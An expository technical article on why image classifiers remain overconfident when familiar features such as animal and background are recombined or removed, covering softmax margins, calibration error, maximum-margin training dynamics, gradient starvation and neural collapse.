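# Why Classifiers Stay Confident When Familiar Features Are Recombined or Removed: Miscalibration under Compositional Shift

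## Confidence, calibration and compositional shift

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes and gives each class a probability. Suppose one is trained to tell cows from camels, using pictures in which every cow stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. It is then given a picture of a cow on sand. This is an example of compositional shift, in which known attributes appear in combinations that were absent from training. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the ground fit the training data equally well, so the data don't determine which rule the classifier will follow. It still outputs a probability, quite possibly one near 1. How far that probability can be trusted depends on the classifier's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence.

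*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a network is trained on pictures that show most cows in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The network fails on cows on sandy beaches because it has learned to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". Both the animal's shape and the colour of the ground are cues here, meaning features of the input that help predict the label in the training data. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested a commercial tagging service on real pictures. It gave a cow in an Alpine pasture the tag "cow" with a score of 0.99, but "cow" was missing from its top five tags for two pictures of cows by the sea. These recognition failures tell us little about confidence in the sense used below, because the service scored many tags at once and the scores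 do not sum to one.

### From raw scores to confidence

For an input $x$ and $K$ classes, a neural network computes $K$ raw scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that largest probability is its confidence, $\hat p=\max_k p_k$.

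A logit margin is the raw score of one class minus the highest raw score among the others. That class can be the predicted one, so that the margin is never negative, or the true one, so that a negative margin means an error. A class margin is the typical or smallest logit margin among all the examples of one class.

With two classes, the predicted-class margin $m$ determines the confidence, $\hat p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. The table gives the confidence for three margins, along with the training loss at each, which is the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class.

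| Predicted-class margin | Confidence | Cross-entropy if the prediction is right | Cross-entropy if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 5.007 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 10.00005 |

The curve is very flat at the top. Suppose a cow on grass gets a margin of 10, and putting the cow on sand halves it. The confidence drops by less than 0.007, which a user who sees only the probability would hardly notice. The margin has to fall to around 1 before the prediction looks doubtful.

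Margins of this size are common. *ADS-C* (2026) measured the gap between the top two logits in trained image classifiers and found medians of 5.5 on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), 8.3 on Tiny-ImageNet and 14.4 on CIFAR-10 (ten classes). The margin was below 1 for 2.4% of CIFAR-10 inputs and 13.4% of CIFAR-100 inputs. With more than two classes, the margin alone does not determine the confidence, because the lower-ranked classes also receive some of the probability. With 100 classes, a margin of 5.5 can give a confidence anywhere from about 0.71, if the other 99 classes have equal logits, to 0.996, if all but one of them have negligible probability.

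Cross-entropy takes account of all the rivals too. *Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy* (2026) gives the exact relation, which with the sign arranged to match the margins above is

$$-\log p_y=\log\left(1+e^{-s}\right),\qquad s=z_y-\log\sum_{j\neq y}e^{z_j}$$

Here $s$ is a true-class margin that pools all the competing classes instead of using only the strongest. With two classes it equals the ordinary true-class margin. The loss depends only on differences between the logits of a single example, as *Fast Single-Class Classification and the Principle of Logit Separation* (2017) points out, so adding a constant to all of them does not change it. Scaling them does change the loss. For example, doubling every logit turns a margin of 5 into one of 10 but leaves the predicted class the same. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) ranks predictions by the gap between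 the top two raw logits, without applying the softmax, partly because rescaling does not change this ranking. Such a gap can rank predictions by how trustworthy they are, but it is not a probability, so there is no direct way to check whether a value of 5 is too high.

### Calibration and its usual measure

A probability can be checked against results. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated when

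$$P\left(\hat Y=Y \mid \hat P=p\right)=p\quad\text{for every } p\in[0,1]$$

where $\hat Y$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat P$ the confidence. Of a hundred predictions made at confidence 0.8, eighty should be right. If fewer are, the classifier is overconfident at that level; if more are, it is underconfident.

No finite test set has enough predictions at exactly 0.8, so the standard measure sorts predictions into bins. Expected calibration error, or ECE, divides the $n$ predictions into $M$ confidence bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ of equal width and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighted by the size of each bin:

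$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) works through a toy example with nine predictions and five bins. The top bin holds three predictions, with confidences of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.83, and two of them are correct. Its mean confidence is 0.867 and its accuracy is 0.667, a gap of 0.2, which is weighted by 3/9 because the bin holds three of the nine predictions. The other occupied bins have smaller gaps, and the ECE is about 0.104, compared with 0 for a perfectly calibrated model.

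ECE depends on the number of bins and uses only the largest predicted probability for each input. It also doesn't measure whether the predictions are useful. Pavlovic notes that a model that answers "cat" every time with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of 0 on data where 70% of the pictures are cats.

When Guo and colleagues applied these tools to CIFAR-100, the average confidence of LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, was close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy. However, the literature review in *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which two newer architectures, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer, combined high accuracy with good calibration. Neural networks are therefore not always overconfident on ordinary test data, but good calibration on such data does not show that a network will be well calibrated on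 new combinations of features, such as the cow on sand.

### What counts as a compositional shift

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, give the formal definition. Describe each input by a list of attributes $z=(z_1,\dots,z_m)$, here animal and ground. Let $p$ be the training distribution and $q$ the test distribution. Write $\mathcal Z^{\text{train}}$ and $\mathcal Z^{\text{test}}$ for the attribute combinations that occur in each, and $\mathcal Z^{\times}$ for all the combinations that one could build from attribute values seen in training. A compositional shift meets two conditions:

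$$p(x\mid z)=q(x\mid z)\ \text{ for all } z\in\mathcal Z^{\times},\qquad \mathcal Z^{\text{test}}\not\subset\mathcal Z^{\text{train}}\ \text{ but }\ \mathcal Z^{\text{test}}\subset\mathcal Z^{\times}$$

Under the left-hand condition, the process that generates images of a given combination is the same at test time as in training. For example, cows on sand look the same as they would have looked during training. Under the right-hand condition, at least one test combination has no training examples, although each of its attribute values appears in the training data.

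Mahajan and colleagues use Waterbirds as their running example. The dataset contains waterbirds and landbirds on water and land backgrounds, and they leave out waterbirds on land. The remaining three of the four combinations still include landbirds on both backgrounds, which is some evidence that the background does not determine the label. The cow and camel example at the start of this section is harder because the training data contain only two of the four combinations and provide no such evidence.

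An absent combination is also a different problem from a rare one, because the training data contain no examples of it to give more weight. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) builds a synthetic cow and camel task in which the background matches the animal in 95%, 97% or 99% of examples, depending on the environment. All four combinations of animal and background occur, so a learner could in principle give the few mismatched examples more weight.

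Several other changes between training and test go by neighbouring names.

| Change | What differs at test time | With cows and camels |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional shift | Combinations of known attribute values that training lacked | A cow on sand |
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs; the chance of each label for a given input stays the same | More pictures taken at dusk |
| Label shift | The mix of classes; pictures within a class look as before | Nine camels for every cow |
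| Image corruption | The quality of the picture | Blur or noise over a cow on grass |
| New attribute value | An attribute takes a value that training lacked | A cow on snow |
| New class | The right answer is not on the list | A goat |

A compositional shift can also be a covariate shift. If every picture shows its animal clearly, the correct label for a given picture never changes, so showing the animals in new settings meets the definition of covariate shift. The practical difference is that compositional shift produces combinations missing from the training data. A standard correction for covariate shift gives more weight to training examples that resemble the test data, but the training set has no cows on sand to give weight to. Calibration under covariate shift is studied separately, for example in *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026).

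Studies of images often sort shifts by what a person would see. *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts* (2021) separates changes of background from corruptions, such as those in the ImageNet-C test set, which alter the pixels without changing the scene. Not every change of background is a compositional shift. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from ten wildlife cameras and tested it at other sites in the same region. Its error rose from 19% at the old locations to 41% at the new ones, though the overall mix of species was similar. This resembles compositional shift but does not meet the definition above, because each new site is a new value of the location attribute. They treat recognizing species absent from training as a separate, open-set problem. Subtype shift falls between a new combination and a new class, because the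 broad class is known but a subtype, such as a breed of cow, is missing from training.

### Three ways for evidence to weaken

Here, "structurally weak evidence" means familiar cues that appear without the combination or arrangement that made them reliable in training. A compositional perturbation is an edit that produces such evidence by recombining, rearranging or removing parts of an input while keeping the remaining parts familiar.

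In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), the foreground of an image $x$ is $x\odot m$ and the background is $x\odot(1-m)$, where the mask $m$ equals 1 on the object's pixels and 0 elsewhere. An experimenter can keep the foreground and either fill the rest from another picture, which recombines cues, or blank the rest, which removes a cue. According to *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026), Xiao and colleagues did both with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and measured accuracy. Their replacement backgrounds varied from image to image, whereas *A Hard Background Pairing* assigns a single background label to all objects of a class. Rearrangement keeps every part but changes its place, as when a picture of a cow is cut into squares and the squares are shuffled.

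These changes affect the evidence differently. An image of a cow on sand contains a cue for the other class. A cow on a blank background has lost a cue, but the remaining cues may be enough to identify the cow. When the cow is shuffled, each piece still suggests "cow", but the pieces no longer form an animal.

Only recombination can meet the formal definition of compositional shift. A blank background or a shuffled layout is a new attribute value that never appeared in training. Even pasting a cow onto sand satisfies the condition $p(x\mid z)=q(x\mid z)$ only roughly, because cutting and blending leave traces that a photograph of a real cow on sand would lack.

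"Structurally weak evidence" is a working description. The field has no standard quantity by that name and no agreed scale for scoring inputs. The closest thing to a measurement was developed for tabular data rather than images. In *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates*, Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026) replace one group of input fields after another with neutral baseline values, recompute the predicted-class margin each time, and count how many groups must be replaced before the prediction changes. The count is exact and repeatable, but it depends on how the analyst groups the fields, which baseline stands in for "missing" and how the procedure chooses the order of removal. They state that the result is relative to the declared protocol.

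### Calibration belongs to a population

A confidence of 0.99 on one weak input cannot clearly be called miscalibrated, because the prediction is either right or wrong, and even a calibrated classifier is wrong on one in a hundred predictions made at 0.99. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) proves a strong version of this for regression, the prediction of a continuous quantity: when no exact input value has positive probability, no test on a finite dataset can verify that a non-random forecaster is calibrated for each individual input. Classification of photographs faces much the same obstacle, since the exact same picture hardly ever appears twice.

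So the claim has to be about a set of inputs. For a set $S$, such as all cows on sand, the simplest version compares two averages:

$$\text{gap}(S)=E\left[\hat P\mid X\in S\right]-P\left(\hat Y=Y\mid X\in S\right)$$

A classifier that is highly confident on weak evidence is miscalibrated when its accuracy on such inputs is lower than its confidence, so that the gap is positive. If a classifier relies on the animal's shape and gets 99% of cows on sand right at confidence 0.99, it has no gap, and lowering its confidence there would worsen its calibration. Ignoring sampling error, the ECE over $S$ is at least the size of this gap, and it can be larger because overconfidence in one bin does not cancel underconfidence in another.

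Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin, and a small group's errors may barely affect the bin's average. Suppose a classifier assigns confidence 0.99 to all 1,000 pictures in a test set. It is right on 99% of the 980 ordinary pictures and half of the 20 pictures of cows on sand. Overall accuracy is 98% and the expected calibration error (ECE) is about 0.01, but the gap between confidence and accuracy for cows on sand is 0.49. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, constructed a case in which the errors run in opposite directions. They generated points in three clusters and set the true log-odds equal to the model's in one cluster, one unit higher in another and one unit lower in the third. Accuracy followed confidence almost perfectly in a plot of all the points, while separate plots for each cluster showed the errors.

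One response is to require calibration on subgroups as well. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) requires it on a very large family of groups that a simple computation can pick out from the data, a condition called multicalibration. This is difficult to check, as *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023) explains, because groups defined by more variables contain fewer observations. Calibration on a withheld combination of features is easier to check in one respect, since the experimenter can specify the combination in advance and collect labelled examples of it.

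Few calibration studies have had reason to measure confidence on recombined features. According to *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), the field long focused on cases where the calibration and test data come from the same distribution, and work on shifted data has only recently begun to grow. If the training data also come from that distribution, and it contains no cows on sand, the test set will contain none either, so a low ECE on it doesn't show whether the classifier's confidence is calibrated on such pictures.

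## Theory: why cross-entropy training keeps confidence high

If the training set has no pictures of cows on sand, the training loss does not directly penalize wrong confidence on such pictures. The model's confidence on them is a side effect of fitting the training pictures. Fitting those with cross-entropy makes the logits large and determines how much each cue contributes to them.

### From the gradient to growing weights

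Training changes a network's weights in small steps that lower the loss. How far a step moves depends on the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes. Writing the cross-entropy of one example as $-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$ and differentiating with respect to each logit gives

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_k}=p_k-t_k$$

where the target $t_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The gradient is the predicted probability minus the target. Gradient descent moves against it, so each step pushes the correct class's logit up and the other logits down.

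Softmax never outputs exactly 1 for finite logits, so the loss never reaches zero and its gradient keeps pushing the correct logit up. The gradient shrinks as the true-class margin grows. With two classes, its size on the correct logit is 0.27 at a margin of 1, 0.0067 at a margin of 5, and 0.000045 at a margin of 10.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) analyze gradient descent on a linear classifier in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. With two classes labeled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$ and one weight vector $w$, the logit margin of the positive class over the negative one is $w\cdot x$. The data are linearly separable if some vector $w^*$ puts every training example on its correct side, meaning $y_n\,w^*\cdot x_n>0$ for all $n$. Adding a small multiple of $w^*$ to any $w$ then increases every training margin $y_n\,w\cdot x_n$ and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize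 it. Gradient descent therefore drives the loss towards zero and the length of $w$ towards infinity.

The direction of $w$ does settle down. Soudry and colleagues prove that after $t$ steps

$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_w\|w\|^2\ \text{ subject to }\ y_n\,w\cdot x_n\ge 1\ \text{ for all } n$$

where the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows much more slowly than $\log t$, and stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector $\hat w$ is the maximum-margin solution, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. It wins out because an example with a large margin $m$ contributes to the gradient in proportion to about $e^{-m}$. As the weights grow, the examples closest to the boundary come to outweigh all the others, and the weights end up as a combination of those few.

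The theorem assumes linearly separable data, a loss with an exponentially thin tail (cross-entropy qualifies), a small fixed step size and no penalty on large weights. It holds for any starting point, and Soudry and colleagues also prove a version for more than two classes. Some of these assumptions matter in practice. In one of their experiments, Adam, an optimizer that adapts its step sizes, reached zero training error but did not converge to the maximum-margin direction. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar, 2018) shows that convergence to that direction also fails for losses with heavier tails. Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared length of the weights, keeps the best solution finite.

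For a new input $x$, the theorem implies a logit of roughly $(\hat w\cdot x)\log t$, so the odds of one class scale as $t^{\hat w\cdot x}$. The model's confidence therefore tends to 1 on every input off the final boundary, including inputs unlike any training example and inputs the model misclassifies.

The training loss falls like $1/t$, but the gap between the current weight direction and the maximum-margin limit shrinks only like $1/\log t$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as lengthening the weights while slowly rotating their direction. The added length leaves the predicted class unchanged but raises the confidence.

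Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network that they trained on CIFAR-10 without regularization.

| Epoch | Length of last-layer weights | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 4000 | 27.5 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The network made fewer mistakes as training went on, yet its validation loss more than doubled because the average loss per mistake rose. If mistakes accounted for all of the validation loss, that average rose from about 4 to about 13, which means the network gave the correct class a tiny probability when it was wrong. These averages are upper limits, since correct predictions also carry some loss, but in a ten-class problem each correct prediction has a loss of at most 2.3 and usually far less.

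The theorem does not cover a whole deep network, but Soudry and colleagues extend it to a network in which only one layer is trained and the hidden units have stopped switching on and off. *Position* (2026) credits Lyu and Li (2020) with an extension to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Lyu and Li also reported that normalized margins kept growing on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR after the training error reached zero.

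*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, uses the maximum-margin result to explain why large-margin classifiers do well on new data, since standard bounds guarantee them low error. Those bounds assume that the new data come from the training distribution, which does not hold under compositional shift.

### A worked example with two cues

Suppose each input has two coordinates. The first describes the ground and is positive for grass and negative for sand. The second describes the animal and is positive for a cow and negative for a camel. The training set has cows on grass at $(3,1)$, labelled $+1$, and camels on sand at $(-3,-1)$, labelled $-1$. The ground is the stronger cue because its values are three times as large as the animal's.

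Both kinds of example push the weights in the direction $(3,1)$, which is also the maximum-margin direction. If the weights start at zero, they point that way from the first step. Suppose training continues until the weights are exactly $(3,1)$, so a cow on grass has a logit of $3\times3+1\times1=10$. This logit is within the range of median margins that *ADS-C* measured.

A camel on grass, at $(3,-1)$, gets a logit of $9-1=8$. The classifier predicts $+1$ with confidence 0.9997, compared with 0.99995 for a training example. Removing the animal cue leaves $(3,0)$, with a logit of 9 and confidence 0.9999. Removing the ground cue instead leaves $(0,1)$, with a logit of only 1 and confidence 0.73.

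The ground's values are three times as large as the animal's, but the ground contributes nine times as much because a larger cue also gets a larger weight. For a strong cue of size $a$ and a weak cue of size $b$, a conflict multiplies the training logit by $(a^2-b^2)/(a^2+b^2)$. The table keeps the training logit at 10 and varies the ratio.

| Strong cue relative to weak cue | Confidence when the cues conflict | Strong cue alone | Weak cue alone |
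|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 1.5 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.956 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.9997 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 0.9997 | 0.9999 | 0.731 |

Equally strong cues cancel when they conflict, so confidence stays high under conflict only if one cue is stronger than the other. A strength ratio of 1.5 is enough to give a confidence of 0.979. When a cue is removed, confidence stays high even if the two were equally strong. Either one alone gives 0.993, because the logit only falls from 10 to 5.

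More training raises all of these numbers except the 0.5. At a training logit of 20, the weak cue alone in the last row would give 0.88 instead of 0.73. But with a fixed step size, the logit grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, so raising it from 10 to 20 would take about 22,000 times as many steps.

A confidence of 0.9997 for the camel on grass is far too high if the label refers to the animal but fine if it refers to the ground, and the training data don't determine which it is. The relative strength of the cues doesn't determine it either, because that can depend on the choice of units. If the animal cue is recorded in units a third as large, $(3,1)$ becomes $(3,3)$, and the confidence when the cues conflict drops to 0.5.

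*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives the example of a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. A network can fit the book's examples perfectly by following the arrows, without learning chess.

### Why one cue comes to dominate

The cues in the worked example have fixed sizes, but a neural network has to learn its features, and it learns some much faster than others. When the network is undecided between two classes on an example, the gradient on each logit has size 0.5. Once a fast-learned cue has brought the example to a margin of 5, the gradient is about 75 times smaller. The network then has very little gradient left for learning a second cue that appears in the same examples. *Gradient Starvation* analyses this effect.

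The analysis treats a very wide network whose weights stay near their starting values, so that its output is approximately a linear function of the weights. A matrix decomposition splits the training data into features, each with a strength $s_j$ and a response $z_j$, which measures how much the network uses that feature. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if making $i$ stronger reduces the trained network's response to $j$:

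$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0$$

*Gradient Starvation* proves that a stronger feature has this effect on a weaker one in a two-class problem with weight decay, when both features appear in the same examples. The proof relies on an approximation in which each example contains mostly one feature and a little of the other, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in an ordinary network.

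A small experiment in the same work shows how abrupt the effect can be. A network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two groups of points in the plane. When no straight line could separate them, it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift of the points opened a narrow gap between the groups, the network trained on the shifted points used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and the Adam optimizer all failed to restore the curved boundary.

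The most direct evidence about confidence comes from an experiment in which networks had to tell coloured digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In training, the colour agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the subset, but in the test set it agreed only 10% of the time. A network trained with ordinary cross-entropy got 23.7% of the test images right. When the digits were erased and only the colour was left, its accuracy was 9.4%, yet it was almost certain of its answers, and the entropy of its predictions, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.00.

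The reversed colours explain the low accuracy but not the high confidence. Colour was never more than 90% reliable in training, so a confidence close to 1 on colour alone would be too high even if the training correlation still held. A second network, trained with a penalty on the size of its logits, also learned the colour and had the same 9.4% accuracy on colour alone, but it was much less confident, with an entropy of 0.41.

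The earlier paper that coined the term, *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), considers a class in which every example contains a common feature and only a fraction contain a rarer one. Neither feature appears in the other class. Under the paper's assumptions, a trained network does not give high confidence to an input that contains only the rare feature, even though that feature identifies the class perfectly. This is the same asymmetry as in the two-cue example, where the animal alone got 0.73.

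A classifier can also favor a cue because it is simple. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify well using that cue alone. One of their datasets places a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. Class one always pairs a zero with a car, and class two always pairs a one with a truck. Either half is enough to identify the class, and the digit is the simpler cue.

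Shah and colleagues tested which half of the image a trained network used by replacing one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Performance fell to chance when they randomized the digits, but randomizing the photographs left performance intact and the distribution of logits essentially unchanged. About half of the images with randomized photographs showed a combination absent from training, such as a zero above a truck, so the test included a compositional shift that hardly changed the network's confidence.

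Shah and colleagues built their datasets to make the effect visible, and they conjecture that it extends to ordinary data. In some of their synthetic data, the networks relied on the simplest cue even when the complex cues predicted the label better. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such experiments lack a general definition of a feature, and they analyze the effect rigorously for networks with one hidden layer.

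These findings seem to conflict with the maximum-margin theorem, because in Shah and colleagues' data a boundary that used all the cues would lie further from the training points than the one the networks learned. *Gradient Starvation* suggests that this mismatch arises because the maximum-margin results for networks concern distances in the hidden layers, where a boundary can be far from the training points even if it is close to them in the input space. The linear theorem is therefore a poor guide to which cue a deep network will use, but its explanation of why the logits grow applies better to deep networks.

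### Inputs far from the training data

High confidence can also come from a network's architecture. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each one its logits are linear functions of the input plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, use this to prove that confidence tends to 1 as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction.

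The argument multiplies an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$. Beyond some point, $\alpha x$ stays inside a single region, so each logit becomes a linear function of $\alpha$. The gap between the top logit and the others then grows without limit, and the softmax confidence approaches 1. The proof requires that no two classes have identical linear parts in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Dividing all the logits by one fixed number, as temperature scaling does, only delays the approach to 1.

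The result applies less to recombined pictures than its title suggests. Pixel values are bounded, so nobody can multiply a photograph by an ever larger factor, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images. In the two-cue example, the camel on grass at $(3,-1)$ is exactly as far from the origin as the training input $(3,1)$, so distance does not explain its high confidence. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, warn against automatically extending the theorem to smooth activation functions, although the smooth GELU network they measured also diverged on both sides of its data.

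Architectural changes can also prevent high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular training points, gives all classes nearly equal probability far from the data, even when trained with the same cross-entropy loss. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that this class dominates the original ones far from the training data.

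### Why confidence often does fall

Softmax confidence is fairly good at spotting unfamiliar inputs, so it can't stay high on all of them. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) notes AUROC scores between 75% and 99% for telling apart images like those in training and images from an unrelated dataset. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input is rated more uncertain than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50%.

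They explain this through the last layer. If $h$ is the list of final-layer feature values for an input and $w_i$ is the weight vector for class $i$, the logit is

$$w_i\cdot h=\|w_i\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between them. The length $\|h\|$ reflects how strongly the input shows features that the network learned to detect, and the angle reflects how familiar their combination is. Images from an unrelated dataset tend to contain few of these features, in unusual combinations, so the length shrinks and the angle widens. Trained networks also tend to space their class vectors evenly, and Pearce and colleagues prove for two classes, for three and for very many that with such spacing a wider angle lowers the confidence.

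This mechanism operates in the two-cue example, where the camel on grass has the same length as a training input, but the cosine of its angle to the weights is 0.8 instead of 1, so its logit falls from 10 to 8. Ranking inputs by confidence would separate such inputs from the training inputs perfectly, with an AUROC of 100%, even though their confidence is only 0.0003 lower. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so detection can be good even when confidence is badly inflated.

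Pearce and colleagues also measured how much two causes contribute to failures to detect unfamiliar inputs. For a standard network trained from scratch on each of five image datasets, the average AUROC was 88.4%, which is 11.6 points below a perfect score. They attribute 4.2 of those points mainly to unfamiliar inputs landing in regions of high confidence, and 7.4 to feature overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar inputs produce the same final-layer features. No score computed from those features can separate such inputs.

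Feature overlap is the more likely problem when cues are recombined. If gradient starvation has stopped a network from learning the animal's features, a camel on grass and a cow on grass will have similar features in its last layer. This is an inference, because Pearce and colleagues tested only unrelated datasets, and they state that their results are not evidence about calibration. Overlap almost disappeared in their networks pre-trained on ImageNet, but those tests did not recombine familiar features either.

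### Whether the loss is at fault

Cross-entropy is a strictly proper scoring rule, so only the true probabilities minimize its expected value. Suppose a share $q$ of the examples at some input belong to class $+1$, and the classifier gives that class probability $p$. The average gradient on the logit is $p-q$, which is zero only when $p=q$. Cross-entropy training therefore penalizes a classifier for assigning 0.99 where the true share is 0.7, provided that the training data include such inputs.

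That proviso matters, as adding the missing combination to the two-cue example shows. If the training set also contains inputs at $(3,-1)$ and 70% of them are labeled $+1$, the loss is lowest when the logit there is $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$, a confidence of 0.7. The logit at $(3,1)$ can still grow without limit. If all the added inputs are labeled "camel" instead, the data are separable again and the maximum-margin direction becomes $(0,1)$, so the classifier ignores the ground. In the limit, adding a single camel on grass has the same effect.

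The same loss and the same linear model can therefore give 0.9997, 0.7 or a confident "camel" for the same picture, depending on which examples are in the training set. When the combination is missing from that set, all three answers are equally consistent with the training labels. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, but that property doesn't favor any of the three, so the optimizer and the architecture determine which one the model gives.

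Cross-entropy is still partly responsible for overconfidence, though. Propriety concerns the expected loss over the whole distribution, but training minimizes the loss on a finite sample in which most photographs appear once, with one label. The loss on each of those photographs is lowest when the network gives that label a probability of 1, even if people would disagree about the label. A network flexible enough to fit every example will therefore keep raising its margins during training. The growing validation loss on CIFAR-10 shows that this harms predictions even on ordinary images, without any recombination.

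### Growing margins and calibration

Growing margins don't prove miscalibration. If every prediction is correct, a confidence of 1 is perfectly calibrated and larger margins bring the classifier closer to it. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, make this exact for a training set on which a network makes no mistakes. Accuracy is then 1 in every confidence bin, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is simply 1 minus the average confidence. With $K$ classes and true-class margins $m_1,\dots,m_n$, they prove that

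$$\frac{1}{K}\,Q\le \mathrm{ECE}\le (K-1)\,Q,\qquad Q=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-m_i}$$

As the margins grow, $Q$ shrinks, which reduces the training ECE. In the two-cue example, the training ECE is about 0.00005, but the gap between confidence and accuracy for camels on grass is 0.9997 if the label names the animal.

Morosini and colleagues also connect calibration to the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss bends as the weights change. With two classes, the curvature with respect to the logit is $p(1-p)$, which goes to 0 as $p$ approaches 1. Large margins on correctly classified examples therefore reduce both ECE and curvature, as long as the logits don't become too sensitive to the weights.

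In experiments by Morosini and colleagues with a small network on CIFAR-10, curvature and training ECE rose and fell together, with average correlations between 0.63 and 0.92 for five optimizers. On test images, the correlation was at least 0.96 for three of them, but only 0.15 for AdamW and slightly negative for Muon, a newer optimizer that equalizes the size of updates in different directions. Muon produced very large training margins and a training ECE near zero, but its test ECE stayed high. They point out that on misclassified test images, the true-class margin is negative but the predicted-class margin can keep growing.

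They then trained a larger network with two added penalties, one on predictions that change under small adversarial edits to the image and one on margins that change steeply with the input. Average test ECE fell from 0.065 to 0.019 with Muon and from 0.081 to 0.056 with plain stochastic gradient descent, without loss of accuracy. It fell only from 0.020 to 0.017 with SAM, an optimizer that favours flat regions of the loss. All these tests used ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

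An upper bound of the same form holds for any distribution of inputs, including one of withheld combinations, but there it is too loose to be useful. It uses the smallest true-class margin within a small neighbourhood of each input. For a camel on grass that the classifier misclassifies as a cow, that margin is at most $-8$, so the input contributes at least $e^{8}\approx2{,}981$ to the average, while ECE cannot exceed 1.

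## Theory: why margins differ between classes

Neural collapse provides a good argument that margins should not differ between classes at all. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named this pattern in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They kept training image classifiers after the training error had reached zero, using three network architectures and seven datasets. Within each class, the last-layer features of the training examples converged until they were nearly identical to the class average. The class averages became equally distant from one another, with equal angles between them, and each class's weight vector lined up with its average.

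### When every class gets the same margin

The arrangement that the averages approach is a simplex equiangular tight frame. For $K$ classes, *Understanding Representation of Deep Equilibrium Models from Neural Collapse Perspective* (2024) defines it as the columns of

$$S=\alpha\sqrt{\frac{K}{K-1}}\;P\left(I_K-\frac1K\mathbf 1_K\mathbf 1_K^{\top}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the length of the columns, $I_K$ is the identity matrix, $\mathbf 1_K$ is a column of $K$ ones, and $P$ places the arrangement in the feature space without changing its lengths or angles. The cosine of the angle between any two columns is $-1/(K-1)$. With two classes, the columns point in opposite directions, and with three, their endpoints form an equilateral triangle.

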